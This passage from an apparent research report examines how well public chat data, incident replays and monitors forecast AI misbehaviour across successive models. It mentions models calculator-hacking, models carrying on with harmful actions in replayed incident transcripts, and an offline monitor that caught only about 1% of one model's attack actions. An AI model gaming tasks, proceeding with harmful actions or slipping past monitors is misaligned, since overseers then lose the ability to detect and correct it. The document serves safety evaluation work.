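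The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too rough for setting a threshold, but it can help compare models. In the similar test by Williams and colleagues, predictions from public data about which of two models would do better in a given category were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replaying the public data also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. The models in the original conversations did not show this behaviour, so it must have come from GPT-5.1. This supports the basic idea of the method, but it is not a second success because the behaviour is the same as before.

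Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with using tools and carrying out longer tasks than for other behaviours. People in 2023 mostly used ChatGPT for short conversations, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. An outside evaluator could reasonably use this data to study how a model behaves in conversation, but not how it behaves when it works alone.

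Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. The ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, on the 11 models that appeared in both. They are unsure why. The public conversations may contain more information about serious risks than expected, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's models.

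### Whether a result carries over to the next model

AI companies replace their models every few months, so by the time anyone has tested an indicator on one model, its successor may already be in use. A nuclear plant, by contrast, may run for decades with much the same equipment.

Rates of ordinary misbehaviour stay fairly similar from one model to the next, which is why a forecast of no change is so hard to beat. But 11 of the 20 rates that OpenAI tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Rates can also change during a single model's deployment, because users ask different things or the company edits the model's instructions. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change between one model and the next.

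Results from incident replays carry over less reliably. Anthropic restarted its three main transcripts just before the harmful actions and let different models choose the next step. The table shows roughly how often each model did not proceed.

| Transcript | Model in the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
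| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The two transcripts point to opposite conclusions. From the first alone, a reader would conclude that Opus 5 had solved the problem and was safer than Mythos 5.1. The comparison is also a little unfair to the original models, since each transcript exists only because the original model misbehaved at that point. Opus 5 would probably look worse in a transcript of an incident it had caused.

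A monitor that works on one model can also fail on the next. The offline monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, in tests of the same kind from the same supplier. If Anthropic had tested the monitor only on the Opus 4.7 transcript, it would have had good reason to trust the monitor and would then have missed the more serious incident. A monitor's hit rate depends on both the monitor and the model, so a company needs to measure it again whenever either one changes.

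Forecasts from old conversations have another weakness: people use a more capable model for different things, and the old conversations don't include requests that nobody would have made of the old model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

A company can at least rerun all its incident transcripts and simulations on every new model, which costs little compared with training one. Anthropic has made its three scenarios a standard part of testing before release. It is also training models on impossible tasks, rewarding them for stopping, a situation much like its main scenario. Future models may therefore improve faster on that scenario than in general. To detect this, Anthropic would have to keep some incidents out of both training and routine testing, and replay them only when it needs an independent check.
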